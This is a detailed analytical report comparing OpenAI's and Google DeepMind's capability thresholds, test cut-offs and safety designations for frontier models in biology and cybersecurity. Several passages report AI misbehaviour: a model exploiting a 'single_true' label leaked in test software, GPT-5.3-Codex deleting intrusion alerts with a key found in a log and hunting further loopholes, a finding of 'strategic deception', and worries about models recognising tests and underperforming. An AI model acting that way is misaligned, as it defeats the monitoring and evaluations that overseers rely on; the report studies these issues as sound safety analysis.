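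As one would expect, the human experts found the published protocols easier. But Astra did better on the unpublished ones, even before any adjustment for refusals, and ProtocolQA is the only High test on which it missed the cut-off. OpenAI doesn't explain why. Something about ProtocolQA's questions or marking may lower models' scores, in which case the miss is weak evidence about their ability to troubleshoot.

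The human baselines also rest on little data. With 12 experts, the 80th percentile on TroubleshootingBench depends on the two or three who did best, and another dozen might have moved the cut-off by several points. For the 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, which OpenAI wrote with the firm Gryphon Scientific and has never published, the baseline is instead the score of the experts' most common answers. That is probably a higher bar than the other three baselines, because a group's most common answer is usually right more often than most of its members are.

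All four cut-offs share a larger weakness. They compare the model with experts, while the threshold concerns how much it helps novices. A model might help a novice a great deal while scoring well below a good expert. The Active Site trial of mid-2025 models suggests that a model could also outscore experts yet help a novice very little in the laboratory. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies may eventually overturn its conclusion that Astra should count as High.

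### When a refusal counts as a right answer

OpenAI counts every refusal as a success so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. This gives an upper bound on what the model could have scored without refusing.

Counting refusals as successes changes the verdict on one test, the tacit knowledge questions. Astra's score of 63.3 percent is 38 right answers out of 60, and the adjusted score of 90 percent is 54. So Astra refused or sidestepped about 16 questions, and needed to get 10 of those right to reach the cut-off of 48. It was right on 38 of the 44 it did answer, or 86 percent, and at that rate it would have got about 52 of the 60. But the questions it refused may have been harder than the rest, and the adjusted score doesn't account for that.

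Counting refused questions as correct works well for showing that a model falls below a cut-off. Astra was still more than eight points short of the ProtocolQA cut-off after OpenAI made this adjustment, so refusals can't account for its low score. The adjustment is nearly useless for showing that a model has reached a cut-off, since a model that refused every question would score 100 percent. It also makes scores hard to compare over time. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

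OpenAI had a more direct way to find out. In its framework, it said it would test with a version of the model that hardly ever refuses for safety reasons, training a separate variant if necessary. It had such a "helpful-only" version of Astra and published that version's scores on most of the tests for Critical. For the High tests, it published scores only for the version that refuses, with the adjustment applied.

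### Whether "three of four" is a rule

OpenAI observed that three of the four tests were above their cut-offs and concluded that Astra "should thus be precautionarily treated as High". The framework contains no majority rule, although this reasoning resembles one, and it doesn't specify how many tests must exceed their cut-offs. If the scores do not cross their cut-offs, the Safety Advisory Group "may" conclude that the model lacks the capability. For a split result, the framework provides only the general instruction that the decision "reflects holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

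The count also depends on OpenAI's own choices. On raw scores, Astra was above the cut-off on two of the four tests, or on three if refusals are counted as successes. OpenAI is considering retiring the tacit knowledge questions and TroubleshootingBench because it thinks models have saturated them or soon will. Without those two tests, the count would be one of two. It is hard to believe that OpenAI would then have declared Astra below High. The decision looks like a judgement, and the count summarises part of the evidence for it.

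TroubleshootingBench is not strictly saturated, because even the adjusted score is less than two-thirds of the maximum. OpenAI was slow to drop it anyway. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, still lists it among the tests on 30 October.

OpenAI's discretion led to a more cautious decision here. Under a strict rule requiring all four tests, Astra would not have reached the threshold, because of a single odd result on published protocols. But the same discretion would let the company explain away a high score when acting on it was expensive, and acting on a Critical result would be very expensive.

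### Four tests for Critical

OpenAI thinks having creative ideas and designing new pathogens are two important obstacles to a model reaching the Critical threshold. All four of its current tests address design. In each, the model predicts the results of experiments that scientists have already done. The three new tests use unpublished data so that a model cannot recall the answers.

| Test | Measure | Cut-off | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | GPT-6 Astra | Astra, helpful-only |
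|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAV capsid packaging | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.528 | – |
| SHP2 protein function | R² | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Phage–plasmid co-evolution | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | – | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The oldest of the four concerns AAV, a virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The model receives 5,000 variants of the virus's outer shell, with measurements of how well each one packages DNA, and predicts the results for another 1,100. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the predicted order is exactly right and 0 means it is unrelated to the measured order. A simple baseline using ESM-2, a freely available protein model, scores 0.288, so Astra's score was about three quarters of the way from that baseline to the cut-off, as GPT-5.6 Sol's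 had been two months earlier.

In the second test, the model is given laboratory measurements for about half of 411 small changes to SHP2, a well-studied human protein, and predicts the rest. The score, R², measures how much of the variation in the measurements the predictions explain, and a perfect score is 1. It rose from 0.30 for Sol to 0.40 for Astra, the only clear gain between them on any of the four tests. Two more gains of that size would reach the cut-off, perhaps within months, though one gain is very little evidence of a trend. The helpful-only version scored lower than the ordinary one, which suggests that refusals weren't lowering the score and that differences of 0.05 may mean nothing.

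The third test uses measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let harmless, non-replicating viruses enter cells. The cells carry different mammals' versions of ACE2, a protein on the cell surface. Both versions of Astra scored close to Sol. In the last test, a virus that infects bacteria evolves alongside its host for 30 days, and the model sees the data day by day and predicts the next mutations. This test's scale is logarithmic, so the remaining gap is larger than it looks. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms and averages over mutations, a model scoring 9.40 would give the mutations that occurred about 24 times as much probability as the helpful-only Astra did.

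For each of the three new tests, OpenAI wrote that "setting an indicative threshold for this task is difficult". It set the thresholds through internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. For the evolution test, it also looked at how well one could predict mutations from those that had recurred in other samples. It based the AAV cut-off on expert guidance too.

For High, OpenAI could give the test to experts and see what they scored, but the relevant comparison for Critical would be the SHP2 score of a model that could help an expert design a new pathogen, and no such model has been available to measure. The experts were giving opinions about a relationship that nobody has observed. A cut-off of 0.60 is precise, but nobody can say whether a model becomes dangerous at 0.45, at 0.80 or at no score on this test.

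OpenAI calls these cut-offs preliminary and expects to change both the methods and the thresholds as it learns more. That is sensible, since so little evidence supports the current numbers. But if a model scored 0.58 and OpenAI then raised the cut-off to 0.70, outsiders would struggle to tell whether it did so because the science had improved or because the change was convenient. OpenAI has published the cut-offs before any model has passed them, which at least makes a later change visible.

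These tests, too, are better at ruling out a dangerous ability than at confirming one. OpenAI reasons that predicting how single changes affect a familiar protein is easier than open-ended design, so a model that does it badly probably lacks the more dangerous ability. Because all four scores fell short, OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical. It did not say what would follow if one or two scores exceeded their thresholds.

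### Two tests that OpenAI dropped

Until Astra, OpenAI used the AAV test and two others to judge whether a model had reached the Critical threshold. It has now retired the other two, and says it was already working on replacements before it began testing Astra. Scores on both retired tests were far below the cut-offs, so retiring them did not remove a result that indicated Critical capability. OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring them concern what the scores meant.

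In the first test, a model had to identify which of five proteins designed to bind to the same spot on a target actually did. OpenAI had set the cut-off at 30 percent after surveying 20 experts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 percent, and both versions of Astra scored 0.0 percent. Picking one protein at random each time would score about 20 percent, so Astra's zero probably reflects how it answered, for instance by naming several candidates, more than ignorance of biology.

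OpenAI deliberately did not tell the models that there was exactly one right answer, but staff found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test's software that contained the phrase "single_true". The leak could have made a large difference to scores. If a model gets credit only for naming the true binder and no other candidates, knowing that there is just one would let a model with no understanding of proteins score 20 percent by guessing, which is two thirds of the cut-off.

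Later results also suggest that a score of zero was a poor measure of what these models can do with proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 models had designed proteins of their own and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets. Designing a binder is a different task from recognising one among near-identical candidates, but a company relying on the retired test alone would have seen no sign of this ability.

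In the other retired test, models had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to transcription factors, proteins that control which genes are active. Astra had to beat Ledidi, a freely available design program, in 90 percent of 550 tasks. It did so in 11.3 percent, and Sol in 13.7 percent. The problem with the test was that other AI models estimated how strongly each sequence would bind, and nobody checked the estimates in a laboratory. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell a real advance in biology from a model that has learned to exploit errors in the estimates. The replacement tests avoid this by using real measurements.

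### SecureBio's results

The same system card includes results from SecureBio, which tested Astra before release with OpenAI's blocking classifiers switched off. Astra scored 57.8 percent on the virology test, a record. SecureBio excludes refused questions, while OpenAI counts them as correct, which explains part of the gap between this figure and OpenAI's adjusted 63.1. Elsewhere Astra did no better than Sol, scoring 65.9 percent against 66.5 on a test about human pathogens and 61.6 against 67.6 on one about highly specialised biology.

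The gains came on tasks that required the model to do something. The helpful-only version of Astra reached 83 percent of the published performance when asked to rebuild biological AI models from papers, compared with 69 percent for Sol. In a test of evading DNA-order screening, it also produced the first answer SecureBio had seen that got full marks on both criteria, although SecureBio's experts doubted how well the method would work in practice. Its average score on that test was almost identical to Sol's (0.728 against 0.726). None of OpenAI's eight current cut-offs applies to either task, so these results could influence the designation only through the advisory group's general judgement.

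SecureBio also tests whether the safeguards work, which matters more once OpenAI has classified a model as High. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, Sol refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90 percent. Sol answered 99 percent of the safe prompts.

### The GPT-6.2 update

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Both models stayed at High for biology, although both had reached Critical in cybersecurity. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that scores fell slightly on the High biology tests and rose a little overall on the Critical ones. Mowshowitz, who reviews each new system card, doubts that the models belong at Critical for biology but is not confident, and worries that they may recognise tests and deliberately underperform.

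Meanwhile, OpenAI's wording became firmer. In 2025 it decided to "treat" models as High without definitive evidence. In the GPT-6 Astra card, it wrote both that the model "reaches" High and that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. For GPT-6.2, it "determined" that the models "meet" the threshold. Test scores cannot explain the change, since they were slightly lower. The safeguards are the same under either description, but a reader who takes "meet" literally would think OpenAI had established that the models had the capability, which a set of written tests cannot establish.

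SecureBio again had early access, from 26 October. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described "mixed changes" and no distinct step up in biological ability. The model scored about 61 percent on the virology test and slightly lower than before on screening evasion. The most important finding was a fault in the safeguards. With the classifiers off, earlier models had refused every request in the screening-evasion test, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. SecureBio reported this, and before the public release OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had blocked every request throughout, so the fault would have mattered mainly if someone had got past the classifiers or had trusted access without them. The test result led OpenAI to change the model within weeks, although no capability threshold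 was involved.

OpenAI also began to examine the parts of the Critical threshold that its four prediction tests don't cover. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) highlights several new exercises. In one, two leading experts in pandemic science used short, open-ended prompts to try to get ideas for new threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They found that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. This is fairly good evidence that the model doesn't meet the "expert" half of the Critical definition, though it rests on two people's judgement and on prompts that imitated a beginner.

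The other half concerns a threat made from start to finish without people. To test for this, the firm Sequitur Research ran a simulated laboratory in which the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments, recover from its own mistakes and interpret the data. The task represented several weeks of work, and nobody guided the model once it had started. OpenAI has not yet set an indicative threshold for this test, meaning a result that would count as a sign of Critical.

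## Google DeepMind's early-warning levels

Like Anthropic and OpenAI, Google DeepMind checks whether a new model has reached a threshold, but it also checks whether one of its next models might. It sets an alert threshold a little below each real threshold, which should give it time to prepare after a model reaches the alert. Between early 2025 and February 2026, four Gemini models reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and one of them also reached the alert threshold for biological and similar weapons. Google concluded each time that the model had not reached the real threshold.

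### Critical, alert and tracked levels

Google calls a real threshold a "critical capability level". According to version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), the company sets each level by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities the model would need. Before Google releases a model at a critical level to the public, an internal governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable. That body relies partly on a safety case, a checkable argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

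Alert thresholds come "marginally earlier" than critical levels. Reaching one signals that the critical level may be reached before the next full assessment. Google then studies how close the model is and draws up a response plan. Most plans are mainly safeguards, but a plan may include moving the alert threshold if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level.

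Version 3.1 also introduced tracked capability levels, which mark harm that is already significant, though not severe. They differ from alerts, which warn of severe harm that may come later. Google applies proportionate safeguards at a tracked level and does not require a safety case.

The warning works only if Google tests often enough. In the framework's first version, Google DeepMind (2024) promised to run its tests "frequently enough that we have notice before that threshold is reached". It aimed to test every time a model's effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 3.1 has no fixed interval. Google carries out a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It repeats the assessment for a later version of the model only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier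 reasons for accepting the risk. It can skip the assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers.

A critical level also comes with a recommended security standard for the model's weights. For the misuse levels, this is now "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups to a level defined by the research organisation RAND. Google's wording allows weaker security if, for example, it matches what other companies apply to similar models, though an independent newsletter post, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, describes the standard as a commitment.

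### Abilities that tests can find and effects that come later

| Level in version 3.1 | Wording | What could show it before release |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear (critical) | Gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios", with "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Tests of uplift, plus an estimate of harm |
| The same field (tracked) | The same uplift, with "material risk" of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm" | Tests of uplift, plus an estimate of harm |
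| Cyber (critical) | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale | Hacking tests, plus an estimate of harm |
| Harmful manipulation (critical, exploratory) | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, "reasonably resulting in" more expected harm at severe scale | Experiments with people, plus an estimate of harm |
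| Stealth and situational awareness (tracked) | Enough of both that, without more safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control" | Tests of both abilities |
| Automation of AI research (critical) | "Can fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost | A trial in which the model does a team's work |
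| Acceleration of AI research (critical) | "Has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Nothing direct, because the effect has to happen first |

The acceleration level is the clearest case of a threshold defined by an effect. A model reaches it only after people have used the model and AI progress has sped up "substantially", a term for which Google gives no figure. There is a reasonable argument for watching effects in this field, because Google's own rate of progress is good evidence. An attacker may work harder than Google's testers to get a model to help with a weapon, but Google doesn't expect anyone to work much harder than it does at using models for AI research. However, this evidence comes only after the model has been used inside the company.

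The automation level describes an ability, so Google could test for it in advance, but the phrase "any team" is ambiguous. It could mean at least one team or every team. A model might be able to replace a small group that tunes training software years before it could replace every research group at Google.

Each of the three misuse levels depends on both a model's ability and a forecast of the harm it would add. Testers can measure whether a model helps someone, but whether that help adds "expected harm at severe scale" depends on how many people would try to cause harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes such estimates for weapons as "highly uncertain" because there is little history to draw on.

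Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI, so a rival's new model does not make the threshold harder to reach. But after a model crosses the threshold, Google must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may take into account that another public model is just as capable and less well protected. The "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warned about can therefore still occur at this stage.

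In November 2025, the stealth level was a critical level called Instrumental Reasoning Level 1, defined in almost the same words. A second level above it covered models that might undermine human control even while people monitored their outputs. Version 3.1 keeps only the lower level and makes it a tracked level. This loosens the requirements in one respect, because a model that reaches it no longer needs a safety case. However, the old levels were exploratory, and Google had attached no explicit rule to them for accepting risk. The new level requires periodic assessments that also cover risky uses inside the company.

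### The first alerts, in 2025

Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro free for anyone to use on 25 March 2025, but published nothing about its safety testing that day. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on 3 April that the company had not issued a model card, its usual short safety document, because it considered the release "experimental". A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google had first given that answer on 2 April, and a week later it had still not published a card. Critics considered this a breach of the transparency promises Google had made at the Seoul summit.

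Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 9 May. People outside Google had been using a version of the model for at least two weeks before they could have learned of any alert. This delay mattered more than it would have for most models because Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first to trigger the cyber alert. In its comparison of companies' published evaluations, the Future of Life Institute lists the model as above the alert threshold but below the critical level for cyber uplift, and below the alert threshold for biological and related weapons.

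Google's main cyber test is a "key skills" benchmark of 50 hacking challenges, which it built with an outside firm. To design it, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years and asked experts what resources each stage had required and how much AI could reduce them. The challenges cover researching a target, writing hacking tools, using existing ones, and staying hidden. Twelve are labelled "hard", meaning hard for a working professional, and Gemini 2.5 models solved six of those.

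A model gets credit for a challenge if it succeeds at least once in 10 to 200 attempts. This is a sensible way to look for an upper limit on what a model can do, but it makes scores harder to interpret. A model that succeeds on 1 percent of its attempts has about a 10 percent chance of earning credit in 10 attempts and an 87 percent chance in 200. Google varies the number of attempts with the model and the difficulty of the challenge, so part of the difference between two models' scores could come from how many attempts each was given.

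The biological alert came with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a variant for harder reasoning problems (*Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, 1 August 2025). This was a closer call than the cyber alert, because Google at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level itself. Google puts such models in a category called "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and protects them accordingly. Anthropic had done much the same with Claude Opus 4 in May, but only Google later concluded, after further analysis, that its model had not reached the level.

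### Gemini 3 Pro keeps one alert and loses the other

Google released its next flagship, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, with a separate report on its framework tests. The model solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges, nearly twice as many as its predecessors. On two of these, it found an unintended shortcut. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that the model could probably have solved both as intended, and counted both as solved.

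Google wrote that this score took Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had already been above it, on a test where models of its generation solved six. Google hasn't published the threshold, so readers can't tell whether it stayed the same and the five extra solutions made no difference to the alert, or whether Google had raised it in the meantime.

The old test could measure little further improvement, and Google had prepared a replacement with 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. In a typical challenge, the model must survey a target, exploit a weakness, map the network behind it and exploit a second weakness. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. Google took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level, and continued to apply safeguards as a precaution.

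A score of zero is good news, but it gives little idea of how close a model is to the threshold. A model able to solve a fifth of all such challenges would still score zero on a random sample of 13 about one time in twenty. Scores on multi-stage tests can also rise abruptly. If an attack has four independent stages, a model that succeeds at each stage 30 percent of the time will complete fewer than one attempt in a hundred. At 70 percent per stage, it will complete almost one in four. Partial scores, such as the number of stages completed, would give much earlier warning than a count of finished attacks.

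Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which Deep Think had reached. Yet it scored notably higher than Deep Think on a LAB-Bench test about cloning DNA, and showed no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which Anthropic and OpenAI also use. Google had changed its method between the two models, when it revised its framework in September 2025. It said it now assessed the additional harm to be expected in the real world more directly, where before it had concentrated on capability in isolation, and called the result "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

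There was evidence for that view. Experts who tried to get help with weapons from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time by summarising public information, but without enough detail to act on. Its answers to nuclear questions were accurate and actionable but offered little that a web search would not. Outside testers found that it might help technically trained people work faster, while people with less training got minimal help and were sometimes worse off. Google also considered preliminary results from Panoplia Laboratories' randomised laboratory trial of novices, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google gave no figures. The Active Site trial, published three months later, also supports that view.

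Google may well have been right that the old alert was too sensitive, and it kept the safeguards in place. The change is still troubling because Google made it after one of its models had set off the alert. Google published neither the old cut-off nor the new one, so outsiders cannot check the change.

| Model | Field | Alert threshold | Critical level | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards |
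| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | Biological and related | Reached | At first not ruled out, later judged not reached | Safeguards as a precaution |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards continued |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Biological and related | Not reached, under a revised method | Not reached | Safeguards continued as a precaution |
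| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | Cyber | Reached | Not reached | Safeguards continued |

Gemini 3 Pro set off none of the other alerts. To test manipulation, Google recruited 610 people in Britain. Some talked with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use, and the rest read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and whether people would donate to a cause or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro was more effective than the flashcards on most measures but not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it used manipulative cues more often. The study tests persuasion directly, but nobody knows how strong an effect on a petition would imply severe harm in an election or a financial panic.

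For AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems that take people several hours each. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts per task. The model roughly doubled the Gemini 2.5 scores on two tasks, but its aggregate score stayed "substantially below" the alert threshold. Google uses this test for both research levels, reasoning that a model that does badly on such narrow tasks is unlikely to speed up AI progress overall. This gives the acceleration level an early warning of sorts, even though the acceleration itself can be confirmed only in hindsight.

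In tests for misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 challenges that require a model to understand its own situation and 1 of 4 that require stealth. Outside testers found that it had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that such behaviour could occasionally come up in real use. They argued that a model this poor at stealth was very unlikely to cause severe harm through it, which is a sound argument only while the stealth scores stay low.

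### From Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* followed in February 2026. According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in company documents, the model had reached the alert threshold for cyber but not the critical level, and safeguards remained active (ConductAtlas, *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*).

On 30 September 2026, Google announced that it would withhold Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). It gave the model first to selected cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* that their version lacked the usual guardrails, and Google said that Argon had already found a critical flaw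 in software that hospitals use worldwide.

The restriction alone does not show which level Argon had reached. Under the framework, Google can count a small, private release as a reason to consider the risk acceptable, whatever the model's abilities. A company might also restrict a model that is good at hacking to give defenders access first.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, presented Google's approach to the model's safety on 13 October, two weeks after the defenders got access. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is the first of the reports discussed here to assess tracked levels as well as critical ones. For the weapons tests, it also examines whether the model recognised that it was being tested and deliberately underperformed. A model that did this could stay below an alert threshold that its real abilities had passed.

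In the same report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, but it also found that some components were becoming automated while people remained involved. Both findings can be true, since speeding up one step of a project helps little if the other steps take as long as before. This limits the usefulness of a threshold based on total speed, because automation could spread through one component after another without reaching the acceleration level until the last slow steps also sped up.

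Google announced a still stronger model, Carbon, on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) advertised its "state-of-the-art cybersecurity and long horizon capabilities". Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index includes Argon and an entry updated on 5 November, but at that point it had none for Carbon. A card on the day of the announcement would have been more useful than usual, because cybersecurity was the model's selling point and Google's alert in that field had been active since the previous year.

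### How wide the warning gap should be

The cyber alert had been on for nearly eight months when Google published the Gemini 3.1 Pro card, counting only from the last update of the Gemini 2.5 Pro card in June 2025. The framework doesn't limit how long an alert can last. Google designed the alert to indicate that a model might reach the critical level before the next assessment, and at least three later models went through assessment without reaching it. The warning may still have been reasonable, since it concerned only a possibility, but an alert that stays on through four models provides no new information about the fourth.

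Google has never given a number for the gap, and "marginally earlier" is vague. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that AI performance in some areas doubles every eight months. At that pace, an alert set 10 percent below a critical level would give a little over a month's notice. An alert at two-thirds of the critical level would give almost five months, and one at half would give eight.

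The gap between an early-warning level and the capability threshold must cover all the progress before the next assessment. It must also cover progress while engineers build the safeguards, unless the company is willing to hold the model back until they finish. Holding it back prevents misuse by the public, but it doesn't protect against theft of the weights or harm from use inside the company, since the model already exists. The gap must also include some allowance for error in the test.

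The March release of Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 6 of the hard cyber challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro, released nearly eight months later, solved 11, a gain of roughly 0.6 a month. At that rate, if Google assessed its models every three months and needed another three months to prepare safeguards, it would want the alert set about four challenges below the critical level, plus a margin for error.

Google's critical level does not correspond to any score on the test it uses for its alert. Gemini 3 Pro solved all but one of that test's challenges, but Google concluded from a different, harder test that the model was still below the critical level. Google has not named a score on the harder test that would count as reaching the level either; its experts review the results and decide. The alert and the critical level are therefore on different scales, and no one, including Google, can calculate the distance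 between them. Anthropic had a similar difficulty with its buffer measured in computing power, which it later abandoned, while OpenAI relied on public warnings ahead of its cybersecurity designations.

Google has not published the cut-offs it does use. It could fairly reply that the science is too young for fixed numbers. Its framework acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis", and it has said that it hopes to publish more about the harder cyber test. But these points don't explain the omission, since OpenAI published ten cut-offs for a single model while calling some of them preliminary. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored the frameworks of twelve companies, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word. A company that copied the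 best existing practice on every point would score 54 percent in that assessment, three times the median.

Widening the gap by lowering the alert would also make it go off more often for models that turn out to be harmless, as may have happened with Deep Think's biological alert. If staff learn to expect false alarms, they will take the next alert less seriously. Several alerts at increasing levels would probably work better than a single one set very low. In cybersecurity, Google could set a second alert at, for example, 3 of the 13 full attack simulations and publish that number before the next model is ready. If a model reached it, Google and everyone else would have a reason to act that they did not already have from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

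## OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds, from High to Critical in seven months

On 1 September 2026, two days before the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had never before placed a model at Critical, the top level of its framework, in any field. It had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February, seven months earlier. Google had so far reported only cyber alerts for its own models.

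### The words that need judgement

OpenAI counts a model as High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". For example, the model could automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", meaning systems whose owners have added protections, or automate the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

A model reaches Critical if it can find and develop, without human intervention, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's makers don't know about, so no fix exists. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

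"Many" could mean five systems or five hundred, and "hardened" is a matter of degree. "Critical systems" might mean power grids and banks, or any software that much of the world depends on, such as a popular browser. The framework adds to the confusion by describing the danger in terms of exploits for "all software", a far higher bar than "many" systems.

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) describes High in different words, as a model that can build "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems" or give real help with elaborate, covert break-ins. The first ability is close to the framework's definition of Critical, so someone who knew only this December 2025 wording could reasonably have called Astra High.

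The Critical threshold for hacking is much easier to test than the one for biology. It concerns what a model can do alone, so testers don't need the volunteers and control group that an uplift trial requires. They can give the model a real browser in a sealed laboratory, ask it to break in, and see whether it succeeds. Nobody can run an equivalent test with a new pathogen. This is probably part of why OpenAI's models reached Critical in cybersecurity first.

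### High, as a precaution

OpenAI's early evidence came from capture-the-flag contests, in which a player breaks into a small prepared system to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. On 10 December OpenAI said it was now planning as though each new model could reach High.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High eight weeks later, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that the company studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that all of them required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI had one test for each skill, with a cut-off it called a "canary threshold". GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests.

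GPT-5.3-Codex only matched its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on professional-level contest problems. On CVE-Bench, which tests how consistently a model can break into 34 real web applications without seeing their code, it succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. It improved much more on the Cyber Range, a set of 15 simulated networks, completing 12 compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. A model gets credit for a network if it completes the attack at least once in 16 attempts.

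OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.2-Codex lacked the consistency required for High. If it fell short on CVE-Bench, the cut-off must have been between 87 and 90 percent. With three attempts at each of 34 applications, that gap is about three successes in 102, which could easily be luck. The Cyber Range result is much stronger evidence that the new model was better.

OpenAI called success on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for High. The Cyber Range had no hardened targets with defenders who might notice an intruder, and GPT-5.3-Codex failed on three networks, including the one designed to test whether it could evade detection. In its first attempts on that network, the model triggered too many alerts. It then found a key in a log file, used it to delete the alerts, and retrieved the flag. After OpenAI closed this loophole, the model kept looking for others without success.

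Results from Irregular, a security firm that tests AI models for several developers, were no more conclusive. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate was 86 percent in simulated network attacks, 72 percent in finding and exploiting flaws, and 53 percent in evasion. GPT-5.2 Thinking, which OpenAI had not treated as High, did as well or better in all three categories, although Irregular ran it with different supporting software. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long, multi-stage attacks.

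OpenAI was therefore right to call the designation precautionary, because the tests could no longer rule out High but came nowhere near showing that the model had reached it. The consequences for users were mild. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests and monitored conversations for signs of an attack, but anyone who logged in could use the model's hacking abilities by default. People who often used the riskier abilities had to verify their identity. The release also led to a complaint that OpenAI had broken California law.

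### Four weeks in August

OpenAI assessed its July model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On the night of 6 August, after a few days of tests on Astra, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical for that model. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also told the White House it planned to delay the release, and suggested that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risk.

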